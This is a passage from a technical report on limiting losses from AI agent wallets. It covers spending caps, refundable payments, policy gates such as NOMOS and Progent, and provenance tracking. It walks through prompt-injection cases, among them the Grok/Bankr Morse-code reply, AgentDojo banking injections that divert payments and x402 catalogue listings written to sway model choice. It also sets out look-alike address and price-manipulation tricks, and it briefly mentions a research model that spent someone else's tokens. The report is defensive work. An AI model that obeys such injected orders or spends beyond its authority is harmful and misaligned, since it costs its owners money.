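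### Delays, revocation and refunds

A delay holds a payment for a set time so that the owner can cancel it. The wallet contract or the provider's server enforces the wait, but somebody has to check the pending payments and hold a key that can cancel them. The agent must not have that key. The delay must be longer than the time between the owner's checks plus the time a cancellation takes to become final. An owner who checks every morning therefore needs a delay of more than 24 hours, and an attacker who knows the routine may attack at the start of a holiday. A one-day delay is fine for an invoice due in a month, but not for a token exchange, because the price will move, or for an x402 payment for data the agent needs immediately.

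An owner who suspects an attack can withdraw the agent's authority by revoking its credential. This works only if the system checking the credential looks up whether it is still valid. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) points out that revocation is extremely hard or impossible if recipients can check a credential entirely offline, while an online lookup slows every transaction. One compromise is a credential that expires after about five minutes unless the agent renews it. The owner can then refuse the next renewal, which leaves the attacker no more than about five minutes.

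Revocation stops new signatures but doesn't always cancel old ones. An attacker may hold a signed transfer and submit it later. Syed and colleagues therefore keep a signed payment charged to the budget even if it seems to have failed, because freeing the money too early could let the agent spend it twice.

Some payment methods let the owner recover money. Banks and card networks enforce refunds of card payments through disputes. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) proposes refundable payments in stablecoins such as USDC. A vault contract holds the buyer's money until an authorised party confirms delivery, then pays the seller but keeps part of the sum in reserve. Refunds come from the seller's balances in the vault and, if those run out, from the operator's pool. The owner has to trust the vault's code and the party that confirms delivery. An attacker who steers the agent will ask for an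 ordinary transfer instead, so the gate has to require the refundable method for any recipient the owner hasn't approved.

### The slow drain

In a slow drain, each payment follows the rules, but together the payments add up to a harmful loss. A gate that checks payments one at a time can't stop the drain because each one passes.

Ghosh's test of repeated exchanges through the attacker's own pool, described earlier, was a slow drain. Proof-Gated Signing didn't prevent it in nine of the ten variants, but the $5,000 session budget held the attacker's gain to between $4,530 and $4,760. In the tenth, the first exchange exceeded the limit for a single transaction, so the gate refused it.

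Without a gate, the same attacks took $5,700 to $10,800. The difference looks modest because the scripts ended after at most 30 exchanges. A longer attack would have taken more from the unprotected wallet, but the budget would have capped the loss at the same amount.

The budget also blocked harmless transactions, because ordinary fees and price movements count as losses too. Ghosh ran five sessions of 40 harmless transactions each, and the budget refused 9 of the 200. The refusals came in three of the sessions, after 23 to 31 transactions. The gate also stopped four expensive exchanges and four transactions that would have failed anyway, so 183 passed. In that test, simulated traders brought the pools' prices back into line after each transaction. Without them, the prices drifted away from the gate's fixed reference prices, and only 155 transactions passed.

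Ghosh suggests making the budget grow with trading volume or measuring it against the expected cost of trading. A budget that grows with volume would suit a busy agent, but an attacker who controls the agent also controls its volume. A budget of 1% of volume therefore has no fixed maximum in dollars unless the owner also limits volume.

### Adding up the worst case

Suppose a company runs four agents, each with a cap of $500 a day, and needs three days to notice a theft and stop them. Multiplying the three numbers gives $6,000, but the company could lose $8,000. If the caps reset at midnight and the attack starts at noon on Monday, the three days end at noon on Thursday and touch four calendar days. The attacker can take $500 from each agent on each of those days. For *N* agents with a daily cap of *C* and *D* days to detection, the worst case is

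*N* × *C* × (*D* + 1).

A rolling cap, which counts spending over the previous 24 hours at every payment, removes the extra day. MetaMask's *Outflow policy* describes such a cap, and Circle uses rolling windows for its daily, weekly and monthly limits. A weekly limit or a low balance reduces the possible loss further.

| Limits on each of the four agents | Most the company can lose in three days |
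|---|---|
| $500 per calendar day | $8,000 |
| $500 in any 24 hours | $6,000 |
| $500 in any 24 hours and $1,000 in any seven days | $4,000 |
| $500 in any 24 hours, from a wallet with $700 and no refills | $2,800 |

Detection time is usually the least certain number in the calculation. OpenAI took about three months to discover that its research model had spent someone else's test tokens. If detection took 90 days, the caps in the first row would allow a loss of $182,000. An owner who can't be sure of noticing a theft quickly should add a monthly cap or keep the balance low, because neither control depends on detection.

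### Spending that a budget misses

These sums hold only if the budget covers every way money can leave the wallet. Ghosh's budget restarts with each session. A daily limit across all sessions would close that gap.

Extra wallets have a similar effect. According to MetaMask's *Trading modes*, each wallet has its own mode, and the one called Beast Mode has no outflow limit. A company that wants one limit for all its agents must either use a component that tracks all their wallets or divide the total among them in advance. Syed and colleagues likewise say that the separate budgets for wallets on several blockchains must add up to no more than the overall budget.

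Overlapping rules can also raise a limit unexpectedly. In *AESP*, an agent with several policies may make any payment that at least one of them permits, so a new $100 limit has no effect while an older policy still allows $1,000. Circle instead enforces the stricter limit when a general limit and a limit for one blockchain both apply.

A standing token allowance lets someone else withdraw money without sending a request to the agent's gate. Circle counts the full amount of a new USDC allowance against the budget when the agent grants it, which is the safe approach. But its policies don't cancel older allowances, which their holders can still use outside Circle's checks. The owner should cancel unneeded allowances before relying on a budget, and check allowances again after revoking an agent's access.

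Off-chain signatures, such as the permits described earlier, can grant the same kind of access. MetaMask doesn't count them in its outflow total, including those for Permit2, a contract that processes permits. An agent with a $500 limit could therefore sign a message that lets an attacker withdraw far more, though MetaMask's threat scan might still catch the message.

### Insurance and loss cover

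Compensation moves part of the loss to someone else without reducing the amount stolen, so the owner has to trust whoever decides the claim and whoever holds the money. By default the owner bears most of the loss. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) describes a bot that sent $250,000 instead of a small tip, and notes that responsibility falls on users. Hua and colleagues report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions.

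Their proposal of October 2026, verifiable agent insurance, would pay claims automatically. It works like this:

1. The agent's provider registers a promise, such as "no payment above $500", and deposits money in a contract on a blockchain.
2. Software around the agent records each tool call and regularly publishes a digest of the record, so that nobody can change it unnoticed.
3. A user who finds a broken promise files a claim and posts a bond.
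4. The provider has three days to supply the record, and loses the claim if the record is missing or altered.
5. An independent verifier tests the record against the promise, and the contract pays a fixed sum if the agent broke it.

The prototype can check whether an agent paid an unlisted merchant or exceeded a per-payment or cumulative limit. It can also check whether the agent took a destructive action without permission, acted outside an agreed scope or sent data to an unlisted recipient. A slow drain would qualify only if the provider had promised a cumulative limit. The proposal can't determine whether the owner owed a payment, so a duplicate invoice from a listed contractor wouldn't qualify.

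Across three benchmarks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, and in 79.8% when agents also recorded permissions and other relevant facts in a structured form. It raised false alarms in about 7% of clean runs. Detection was above 90% on AgentDojo, the benchmark that includes banking attacks, but some of its promises included details of the attack, such as the exact phishing link. A real provider wouldn't know those details in advance, so the lower overall figures are a better guide.

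The scheme assumes that the provider installs the recording software correctly and that the verifier is honest. The payout may be much smaller than the loss, and each promise pays out at most once per session. Hua and colleagues also warn that a provider could deliberately break its own promises in sessions it controls, emptying the deposit before real users claim. A user can check the deposit before a session starts, but it may be gone by the time they file a claim.

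MetaMask already sells loss cover, called Transaction Shield, for $9.99 a month. Consensys' *MetaMask Transaction Shield Limited Supplemental Terms of Use* (2025) limits it to 100 transactions and $10,000 a month, and states that it is "not insurance". The cover applies when MetaMask's screening marked a transaction as covered and failed to detect the risk. The terms exclude, among other things:

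- keys compromised through the subscriber's behaviour, including phishing and malware
- a "purely economic loss", where the transaction worked as expected but turned out badly
- permissions granted before the subscription began
- theft through a flaw in someone else's contract

MetaMask's *How to protect your transactions with Transaction Shield* adds that the cover excludes person-to-person transfers and signatures submitted more than five minutes after the owner signs. The $2,000 payment to a false contractor's address would probably count as a person-to-person transfer. A slow drain through a bad pool looks like an economic loss. Even if MetaMask covered such losses, a subscriber can have only three active claims and must file each within 21 days.

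It is also unclear how far the cover extends to agents. MetaMask advertises it in the documentation for its agent wallet, which runs from the command line, but according to the help page, eligible transactions must take place in the browser extension. An owner who is counting on the $10,000 should ask MetaMask to confirm in writing that it covers their agent. Until MetaMask does, the owner should not subtract any reimbursement from the maximum loss in the threat model.

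### Keeping the agent useful

An agent with very small limits may not be worth having. Circle's default limit of 100 USDC a month would cover only a twentieth of the contractor's $2,000 invoice, and an owner who keeps raising the limit to get work done will end up with little protection.

Part of the problem comes from measuring turnover when the owner cares about losses. MetaMask counts an exchange of $10 from USDC to ETH, followed by one from ETH to DAI, as $20 of outflow. A trading agent with a $500 limit could use it up by exchanging the same $100 five times, even if it lost only a dollar or two in fees. Ghosh's budget counts the loss instead. If exchanges cost 0.5% on average, a $5,000 budget covers about $1 million of trading, but the gate needs accurate prices and balances to calculate the loss.

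Counting losses doesn't help with payments to other people, because a purchase and a theft reduce the balance in the same way. The owner can still set different limits for different recipients, for example $2,000 a month for a contractor at a confirmed address and $50 for anyone new. If most invoices come from regular suppliers, the agent can pay those suppliers without being able to send a stranger as much.

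For the remaining payments, the wallet can ask the owner for approval. MetaMask's Guard Mode does this for payments above the daily limit. The agent can still make larger payments, but an attacker can get past the limit by deceiving the owner. A low balance still limits the loss if that happens. But an owner who needs an agent to pay strangers $10,000 at short notice has to accept that one successful attack can take that much.

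## When the attacker supplies what the rules check

A rule that allows payments of up to $2,000 a month to a contractor "at a confirmed address" protects the owner only if somebody confirmed the address reliably. If the owner copied it from a forged email, the gate will apply the rule correctly and still approve payments to the attacker, because they match the address on file.

Ghosh lists accurate prices and honest token contracts among the trusted components for this reason. A threat model should do the same for every fact a gate reads. For each fact, the owner should ask who writes it, who else can alter it before the gate reads it, and whether a source outside the attacker's control confirms it.

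| Input | Who usually writes it | How an attacker can falsify it | Possible confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The payee, on an invoice or web page | Edit the document or pose as the payee | A call to the phone number in the signed contract |
| Amount | The payee | Inflate the bill | A purchase order that predates the invoice |
| Purpose | The payee or the agent | Describe one service and deliver another | A record from whoever received the work |
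| Price | An exchange pool or a price service | Trade in the pool to move its price | Prices from several unrelated markets |
| Chain data | A server that reads the blockchain | Break into the server | Servers that other companies run |
| The agent's permission level | The wallet service | Send the wallet a token that unlocks more functions | Settings that the owner has signed |
| Payment history | Anyone who pays the account or receives money from it | Send a small payment in order to appear in it | The wallet's own log of approved payments |

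A second source helps only if someone other than the attacker wrote it. For example, anyone who calls the phone number on a forged invoice to check the account number will reach the forger, who will confirm it.

Prices can have the same problem. Suppose a gate takes its reference price from an exchange pool that holds 100 WETH and 250,000 USDC, which makes one WETH worth $2,500. If the pool keeps the product of the two amounts constant, as many do, an attacker who adds 250,000 USDC takes out 50 WETH and raises the price to $10,000, ignoring fees. If the agent then buys a little WETH from this pool at about $10,000, the gate calculates almost no loss, because the offer and the reference price both come from the pool. Ghosh's guarantee assumes an accurate reference price, so it wouldn't cover a gate that reads this pool.

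### Known payees: NOMOS and Progent

Payment history lets a gate recognise regular payees without asking the owner each time. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses it in a gate built from a written policy. A language model turns the policy's clauses into candidate rules, and ordinary code repairs or discards the rules that can't work. The finished gate doesn't use a language model. It takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so its decision doesn't change if an injection persuades the agent to claim that the user approved a transfer.

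For the banking tasks in AgentDojo, the policy produced three rules:

- A payment may go only to a payee whom the user has named or who appears in the transaction history.
- A new password must come from the user's own messages.
- The agent may make a change only if the user has asked for one.

Without the gate, the attacker succeeded in 46.5% of 288 trials. With it, no attack reached the attacker's account. The agent still tried to use the attacker's account number or password in 122 of the trials with the gate, and the gate blocked every attempt, so the result doesn't depend on the model being cautious. In a further 144 trials with an attack adapted to the defence, the agent was fooled in 61, and the gate again blocked every attempt.

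In 8 of the 288 trials, however, the agent made a payment that the user hadn't requested to somebody the user knew. Most of these payments came from an injection asking for a transaction that included the account number of a friend the user had recently eaten pizza with. The agent sent the money to the friend instead of the attacker. The eight trials cost the user $710 in total. With a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, the agent diverted payments to known payees in 11 of 140 trials, totalling $41,250. Most of that money went out in four instalments of $10,000, during a task where the user had only asked a question.

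The third rule should have stopped these payments, but it counted a payment as requested if the user had named the payee or the payee was in the history. For payments, this was the same check as the first rule. Yu and colleagues say that closing the gap would require a rule that connects each payment to a request for that payment, but they haven't tested one. Their result supports a guarantee that money won't go to an unknown account, but not that the user wanted each payment, so a dishonest contractor who is already in the history could still receive unwanted payments.

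The researchers compared their gate with Progent on the same banking tasks, using the same model for both. Unlike the gate, Progent gets its rules from a language model, which reads the user's request for each task and writes limits on the tools the agent may use and the values it may give them.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack | User tasks completed without an attack |
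|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Progent let 16 attacks through. Twelve came from two tasks, in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill "like last month" or the bill in a particular file. The other four involved a refund to someone in the transaction history. None of these requests contained an account number, so a rule derived from the request could not restrict the payment to the right recipient, and the attacker's account number passed the check. The NOMOS rule came from the bank's policy and applied however the user phrased the request.

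This comparison is better evidence about where a rule should get its recipient than about which product to choose. NOMOS's developers ran it, wrote the banking policy themselves, and used a fairly small model to write Progent's rules. Progent's developers report attack success rates of 1.0% with automatically written rules and 0% with human-written rules. The difference in tasks completed without an attack is based on 16 tasks and could be due to chance.

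A gate also has to find the right field in the proposed action. In an earlier set of NOMOS rules for the workplace chat service Slack, one rule looked for a field called "recipient" in tools that had no such field. Because the field was missing, the rule let the action through, and all 15 successful attacks in that test used this gap. A gate should refuse the payment if it can't find a value it needs.

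### Payment histories that strangers can write

AgentDojo's attacks can change the text in existing records but can't create new ones, so the banking results don't show what happens when an attacker adds a payment to the account's history. Yu and colleagues warn that someone could become a known counterparty by sending the account a small, unsolicited payment. On a blockchain, anyone can do this for the price of the network fee.

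Look-alike addresses make the trick more dangerous. An Ethereum address has 40 hexadecimal characters after its prefix, and wallets often display only the first and last few. An attacker can generate keys until one produces an address with the same first four and last four characters as the contractor's. This takes about 16⁸, or 4.3 billion, attempts on average, which is feasible on a single modern graphics card. The attacker then sends a tiny payment from the new address so that the address appears near the real one in the history. When the owner asks for a payment to "the same address as last month", the agent may copy the wrong entry. The owner may not notice the error if the approval screen shows a shortened address.

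A gate that checks all 40 characters of the address against an allowlist written by the owner will refuse the payment. A gate that accepts any address in the history will allow it, even though it also compares every character, because the false address is in the history.

Yu and colleagues suggest restricting which entries count, for example by direction or age, or asking the user to confirm them. Filtering by direction alone isn't enough if the gate reads the history from the blockchain. Many token contracts let anyone record a transfer of zero tokens from somebody else's address, because a zero-token transfer requires no allowance. The false recipient then appears to have received a payment from the owner. The wallet service is safer if it keeps its own log of payments the owner approved and recognises only the payees in that log.

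### Tracking where data came from

Data provenance is a record of where each value came from. NOMOS uses a simple form of it when it checks whether an account number appeared in the user's messages. This kind of matching can approve a value that appears there only by coincidence. In one office task, the gate blocked the agent from deleting file 11, which the user had asked it to delete. The agent then deleted file 1, and the gate allowed it because the request contained a "1" as a list number.

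Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Steering*, track sources in more detail. Their system stores the inputs and outputs of every tool as database tables and checks each proposed action against them. In one example, a user asks the agent to reorder a shirt. During checkout the agent checks email for a verification code, and the inbox also contains an advertisement telling it to buy diet pills. The pills have a valid product number, so a check of the number's format would pass. But a provenance rule requires the number to match the shirt in the user's order history, so the system blocks the purchase and tells the agent which rule it broke and where to find an acceptable product.

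This feedback helps the agent finish the original task. Across four benchmarks, the method reduced attack success rates from 30–74% to 0.2–14% and raised task success by up to 12.7%. However, the rules were specific to each task. A language model drafted most of them from the user's prompt, and the researchers checked them by hand. An owner whose agent makes many kinds of purchases would have to keep writing and checking such rules, or trust a model to do it.

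Labels must also survive when the agent summarises or rewrites a text. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes an agent that saves a tip from a stranger's email about a daily "health check". Days later the owner asks for "that daily health-check we got the email about", and the agent schedules a job that reports to the attacker's web address. The owner did ask for the job, so it would pass a check on who gave the order. In the paper's design, the saved note carries the email's label, and so does everything the agent writes after reading the note. Because the label shows that a stranger's text contributed to the job, the gate requires the owner's single-use approval for that exact action.

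But labels spread quickly. Once the agent has read one stranger's invoice, all its later actions in the session carry that invoice's label. Even an unrelated payment may then need approval, which makes approval fatigue more likely. Maloyan and Namiot offer a proof that depends on seven assumptions about the software, but they haven't yet measured how well the design stops attacks or how many approval requests it produces. Their published code implements five of the ten checkpoints the design requires.

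The cost to legitimate work depends on how often the agent has to act on something it found by reading. Yu and colleagues measured it in four settings without any attack:

| Setting | Tasks completed without the gate | Tasks completed with NOMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Office work | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The drops in travel and banking could be due to chance, but those in office work and Slack are too large to be chance. A typical Slack task is to summarise an article a colleague posted and send the summary to the team. The agent has to open a link from a message, which is also what an attacker would instruct it to do through an injection.

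Paying a new supplier from a bill has the same difficulty. The supplier's account number appears only in the bill, and NOMOS refused a legitimate payment of this kind. When the owner names a bill, a looser rule could accept any account number in it. But that rule would also accept an attacker's number if the attacker had added it to the bill. Provenance can establish, for example, that a number came from the supplier's email account, but not whether an intruder was using that email account at the time.

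The owner can instead confirm each new supplier once, by phone or in person, and then let the gate handle later payments. A company with twenty regular suppliers needs twenty confirmations, plus another whenever a supplier changes banks. An agent that buys data from a different website every few minutes can't work this way and needs a low limit on payments to unknown sellers.

### How Grok's reply became a payment order

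In the Grok theft of May 2026, the gate accepted the attacker's order as the wallet owner's. Bankr gives control of a wallet to whoever controls the matching X account, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*. A post from Grok's account could therefore serve as an instruction from the wallet's owner. Grok translated the attacker's Morse code in a public reply that tagged Bankr's bot and contained an instruction to send the tokens, and the bot treated the reply as an order.

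Grok's account did post the reply, but the attacker wrote the payment order in it. Grok may have only answered a translation request, which would be harmless if no other program treated its replies as payment orders. Provenance tracking inside Bankr would have shown only that the text came from Grok. To identify the attacker as the author, Bankr would have needed a label from Grok's software, carried through a public post.

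Accounts differ on how the wallet got the Bankr membership token that reportedly widened its transfer privileges. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* gives the same version as earlier in this report, that the attacker reportedly sent it to the wallet. According to CryptoSlate, the attacker identified a token that was in the wallet before the incident. If the attacker sent it, a stranger could raise the wallet's permission level by sending it a token. If it was already there, the attacker only used privileges the wallet already had. The token's transfer history on the blockchain should show which version is right. Either way, holding a token is poor evidence that an owner wants an agent to have more power, because people can generally send tokens to an address without its owner's consent.

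The attacker's post has since disappeared, so CryptoSlate relied on other people's descriptions of it, some of which mention further formatting tricks. Estimates of the tokens' value range from $150,000 (OECD) to $200,000. The recipient reportedly sold the tokens soon after the theft, according to the AI Incident Database.

Bankr has since put a stronger block on Grok's account. It also pointed owners to existing controls, including a setting that stops the bot from acting on replies on X. Any other account that automatically repeats strangers' text could still be used the same way. A recipient allowlist outside the language model would have stopped this payment no matter who wrote the order, as long as the membership token couldn't change the list.

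### The KelpDAO theft

The weakness behind the theft from KelpDAO on 18 April 2026 could also affect an agent wallet's gate, though no AI agent took part in the theft. KelpDAO issues a token called rsETH and ran a bridge that let holders move it between blockchains. The bridge held rsETH on Ethereum and released it when someone locked the same amount on another chain. A contract on Ethereum can't read another blockchain directly, so the bridge relied on a verifier, a service that monitors the other chain and signs a message when it detects a deposit. LayerZero Labs, the company behind the bridge's messaging system, operated the only verifier the bridge required.

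LayerZero Labs (2026) gives this account of the attack in its incident report:

1. On 6 March, the attacker tricked a LayerZero developer into downloading a malicious code repository. Malware then stole the credentials that kept the developer logged in to the company's systems.
2. From 30 March, the attacker used those credentials to explore the company's cloud systems.
3. Between 16 and 18 April, the attacker altered the running software on two servers that told the verifier what was on the blockchain. The servers gave the verifier false answers and gave the company's monitoring tools true ones.
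4. At 16:30 UTC on 18 April, the attacker flooded outside data providers with traffic. The verifier could no longer reach them and fell back on the two compromised servers.
5. At 17:35, the verifier had signed a message about a deposit that didn't exist, and the bridge released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million.

The security firms CrowdStrike and Mandiant investigated the theft and attribute it to North Korea with high confidence. The verifier signed with its own key, which the attacker hadn't stolen, so the contract on Ethereum was correct to accept the signature as valid. The verifier was also supposed to wait until the deposit had enough confirmations, meaning later blocks that make a reversal unlikely. This didn't help, because the compromised servers also supplied the evidence that the deposit was final.

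The monitoring tools failed as a second source because the servers could distinguish their requests from the verifier's. A useful monitor has to compare the answer the verifier received with one from an independent server. LayerZero Labs says it is developing such a comparison. The outside data providers could have exposed the false answers, but the verifier could keep working without them, so the attacker only had to overload them, which is much easier than breaking into them.

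The attack also harmed people who had trusted the stolen tokens. The security company OpenZeppelin reports that the attacker deposited 89,567 rsETH with the lending service Aave and borrowed $190 million against it. Aave's contracts worked correctly too, but they accepted collateral that was no longer backed by anything.

The sources disagree about who is responsible for the single verifier. LayerZero Labs says that KelpDAO had changed its settings from two required verifiers to one, and that a second would have forced the attacker to deceive both at once. OpenZeppelin says the single verifier was the default, which KelpDAO kept although LayerZero's documentation recommended at least two. It also mentions a debate over whose documentation had encouraged the choice. LayerZero Labs has an interest in its own version, and OpenZeppelin sells reviews of such settings. The blockchain records explicit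 changes to the settings, so it should help show whether KelpDAO reduced the number of verifiers or kept the default.

Regardless of who chose the setting, LayerZero Labs ran the servers that returned false data and was willing to act as the only verifier. It now refuses to act alone and plans defaults that require at least three verifiers. Its signing service must also get matching data from several sources across different providers, hosting environments and regions.

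An agent wallet has a similar weakness if its gate simulates payments using data from one server. A false answer about a contract's code or a token balance can make a harmful payment look safe. A post-condition in the wallet contract offers better protection because it reads balances on its own chain when the payment executes, instead of relying on the server. It still depends on someone outside the chain for the state of another blockchain, the market price of a token or the contractor's real account number.

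### What an x402 payment buys

A payment can have the right amount and recipient and still be for the wrong thing. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) examines this problem in x402, the web payment protocol introduced earlier. In x402, the agent signs a payment and sends it with its request. The server then usually asks a company called a facilitator to verify the payment and submit it to the blockchain.

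The researchers audited three software kits for adding x402 to a website. None of them tied a payment to the item it was meant to buy, so a client could sign a payment for one item and use it for others on the same server. The researchers also sent 1,000 simultaneous copies of one $0.001 payment to a public test service. In the strongest result, the service answered 248 of them as paid, although the blockchain recorded only one payment. The seller bears this loss, since it supplied 247 answers without being paid.

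In another attack, the buyer pays and gets nothing. A signed payment may pass through equipment between the agent and the seller, and anyone who can read it there can submit it to the blockchain before the seller does. The seller's attempt then fails because the payment has already gone through, and the seller refuses to provide the service. Li and colleagues showed this with a payment of 0.0001 USDC on a test network. The buyer's gate would have approved the payment, since the right amount went to the right address. If the agent tries again, the owner pays twice.

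An attacker can also influence which seller the agent chooses, before any payment reaches the gate. Agents can find paid services through catalogues, where sellers write their own descriptions. Li and colleagues added one listing with text designed to appeal to language models, and three models chose it between 68.8% and 71.8% of the time. In a separate test with more ordinary descriptions, a single false listing received 27.5% of the choices, and five listings from the same attacker received 60.2% in total. An agent may mistake five listings with different names for competing sellers.

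The proposed payment fixes deal with reuse and interception. The signed payment should name the item, the facilitator allowed to submit it, the amount and an expiry time. Before releasing anything, the server should check that the item matches the request and mark the payment as used. The proposed fixes for catalogues are to check sellers' descriptions and make it harder to register many false identities.

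These measures can prove that a payment was for a weather forecast, but not that the forecast is any good. Li and colleagues left fully malicious sellers out of their threat model. Against such a seller, the owner needs a small limit for each purchase or a refundable payment, with someone other than the seller confirming delivery.

### How much confirmation is enough

Some controls depend on few outside facts. A cap of 500 USDC a day, enforced in the wallet contract, survives a forged invoice, a relayed order and a false market price because it counts only the USDC leaving the wallet. An allowlist survives the same attacks if the owner confirmed each address through a separate channel and no outsider can add to the list. Controls that use prices, payment histories or data from other blockchains survive only while enough of their sources are honest.

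The number of sources a gate needs depends on how many the attacker can corrupt and how many can go offline. Suppose the attacker controls up to *f* of them. The gate must then require at least *f* + 1 matching answers, so that the corrupted sources can't reach the required number by themselves. If a further *d* sources may be offline, the gate can keep working only if *f* + 1 honest ones are still available, so it needs

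2*f* + *d* + 1

sources in total. With one dishonest source and one offline, that means four sources, any two of which must agree. The sources should all report on the same block, or honest ones may disagree merely because one is slightly behind.

An owner who can tolerate delays needs fewer sources. If the attacker controls at most *f* sources, and *f* + 1 must all answer and agree, the attacker can block payments but can't get a false one approved. This is usually the better choice for a large invoice, because it can wait a day. LayerZero's verifier instead kept signing after it lost contact with the outside providers.

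These formulas count sources that an attacker has to corrupt separately. LayerZero's two compromised servers were in different regions, but one developer's stolen credentials led the attacker to both. Suppose each of two servers has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year. If the risks are independent, the chance that both are compromised is 0.01%. If half of the compromises come through an administrator's account that controls both servers, the chance is at least 0.5%, fifty times higher. Adding a third server under the same account wouldn't bring the chance that all are compromised below 0.5%.

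Reliable estimates would require records of how often data providers fail together and why. An owner without those records can still test a copy of the wallet by making one source return false data, taking the others offline and checking whether the gate still approves a payment. The owner should repeat the test for each administrator account, cloud provider and software package that several sources share, since any one of these could corrupt all of those sources at once.

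How much to check also depends on the size of the payment. A five-minute call to the contractor is worthwhile before the first $2,000 payment to a new address, but not before a one-cent purchase of data. If an agent makes 10,000 one-cent purchases a day, the owner can skip the calls and cap the daily total at $100.

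## When the approvers are compromised

An owner who phones the contractor to confirm an address still has to approve the payment on some device. The approval designs described earlier assume that this person is honest and that the device works correctly. Kodathala and colleagues, for example, exclude a compromised phone from their threat model. If either assumption is false, an attacker can obtain an approval with a valid signature, which the gate can't distinguish from a genuine one.

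Attackers can do this in four ways, and different controls survive each.

| The attacker | Trusted display | Effect binding | Second approver | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceives an approver over weeks | Survives if the payment is disguised, but not if only the reason for it is false | Survives | Survives if the attacker hasn't deceived both | Survives if someone else checks the facts in time |
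| Compromises a device or signing screen | Fails | Fails, because the approver signs the attacker's payment | Survives if the second device and its software are sound | Survives if someone reads the pending payment on a sound device |
| Steals approval credentials | Fails, because the approver sees no request | Fails if the attacker has the signing key | Survives if the attacker lacks the second credential | Survives if an alert reaches someone who can cancel |
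| Is a corrupt insider | Fails | Survives | Survives unless the two collude | Survives if someone else watches and can cancel |

Even where effect binding survives, an approver can be persuaded to approve a theft. A second approver may not help. If an impostor exchanges friendly emails with a company for six weeks and then asks it to pay a new address, a colleague who has read the same emails will probably approve the payment too.

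The risk from stolen credentials depends largely on which ones the attacker took. A session token, the piece of data that keeps a user logged in, is easier to copy than a passkey held in a phone's hardware. A copied token is enough if the gate accepts approvals from anyone who is logged in, but the attacker also needs the key if the gate requires a fresh signature for each payment.

A corrupt insider can abuse their own access without deceiving anyone or stealing credentials. Rekt's *Drift Protocol* quotes Taylor Monahan, a security researcher at MetaMask, who believes that North Korean IT workers have infiltrated at least 40 crypto platforms at some point. This is one researcher's estimate, but a company with several approvers should still plan for one of them to be dishonest.

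### Bybit: three approvals through one web page

The crypto exchange Bybit kept a large reserve in a multisig wallet, a smart-contract wallet that acts only when enough of its listed keys have signed. Bybit's wallet required three of six keys, according to Cyfrin Updraft's *Case Study Bybit Hack*. On 21 February 2025, three signers approved what they took to be a routine transfer between the exchange's own wallets. The transaction instead gave control of the wallet to an attacker, who took about $1.5 billion. The theft, which involved no AI agent, was the largest crypto theft on record until the Binance theft of October 2026.

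The signers used a website run by Safe, which makes the wallet software. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) reports the findings of Safe's investigation with the security firm Mandiant. The attackers compromised a Safe developer's laptop on 4 February and copied the session tokens for the company's cloud account, which let them bypass its multi-factor login. They timed their activity to match the developer's working hours. Safe's website then served malicious code between 19 and 21 February.

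Other accounts agree that the attack began at Safe, the wallet provider. In a statement published by the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025), the wallet team blamed a compromised developer machine for a "disguised malicious transaction" and said outside researchers had found no vulnerability in Safe's contracts or source code. Sygnia, a security firm hired by Bybit, traced the malicious code to Safe's infrastructure and found no compromise of Bybit's own, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*.

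*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs what the signers saw. When a Bybit signer approved a transfer from the targeted wallet, the altered page sent a different transaction to the signer's wallet device for signature. It then restored the original details, so the next signer probably saw the intended transfer as well. The page worked normally for everyone else.

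The signers did have a second display, on their hardware wallets. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, he said that Safe's web address and the details on the page looked correct, and that he hadn't verified the data on his hardware wallet. His account doesn't establish whether the other two signers read theirs.

Reading the device's screen might not have revealed the alteration. Rivas and colleagues compared the intended and altered transactions as a wallet would display them, and found that both consisted largely of codes few people can interpret. The most important difference was a setting that let another contract's code run with the wallet's authority. Even that setting could have looked normal, because Bybit had signed a genuine transaction with it in January.

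Rivas and colleagues criticise the signers for approving data without checking it carefully, while Safe called the difficulty of verifying transactions an industry-wide problem. Careful checking could have prevented the theft, but a company shouldn't rely on three busy people to decode a routine transfer by hand. Rivas and colleagues also suggest an internal service that tests each transaction against fixed policies, and a simpler wallet contract that can only make ordinary transfers. The simpler contract is the stronger control because it would have rejected the attacker's transaction even if every person and every screen had failed.

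### Drift Protocol: approvals signed in advance

Drift Protocol is an exchange on the Solana blockchain. A five-member Security Council controlled its settings, and by April 2026 any two members could change them with immediate effect. On 1 April an attacker used two members' approvals to become the exchange's administrator. The attacker then made Drift accept a nearly worthless token as collateral at an inflated price, relaxed the withdrawal limits and took about $285 million. No AI agent took part in this theft either.

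The attacker had collected the approvals in advance. A Solana transaction normally expires soon after signing unless someone submits it. A feature called a durable nonce removes this time limit, which helps people who keep their keys offline. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) explains that a signer can't withdraw such an approval unless whoever controls the nonce account updates it. BlockSec reconstructs the sequence from blockchain records and Drift's own timeline:

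1. By 23 March, two council members had signed transactions that used durable nonces.
2. On 27 March, Drift changed the council's membership, which made those approvals invalid.
3. By 30 March, the attacker had obtained enough approvals from the new council.
4. On 1 April, about a minute after Drift made a legitimate test withdrawal, the attacker submitted the signed transactions and took control.

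Investigators haven't settled how the attacker got the signatures. In an early analysis, BlockSec attributed them to phishing or misleading signing requests. In its first statement, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), Drift referred to "unauthorized or misrepresented transaction approvals" and said there was no evidence of stolen recovery phrases.

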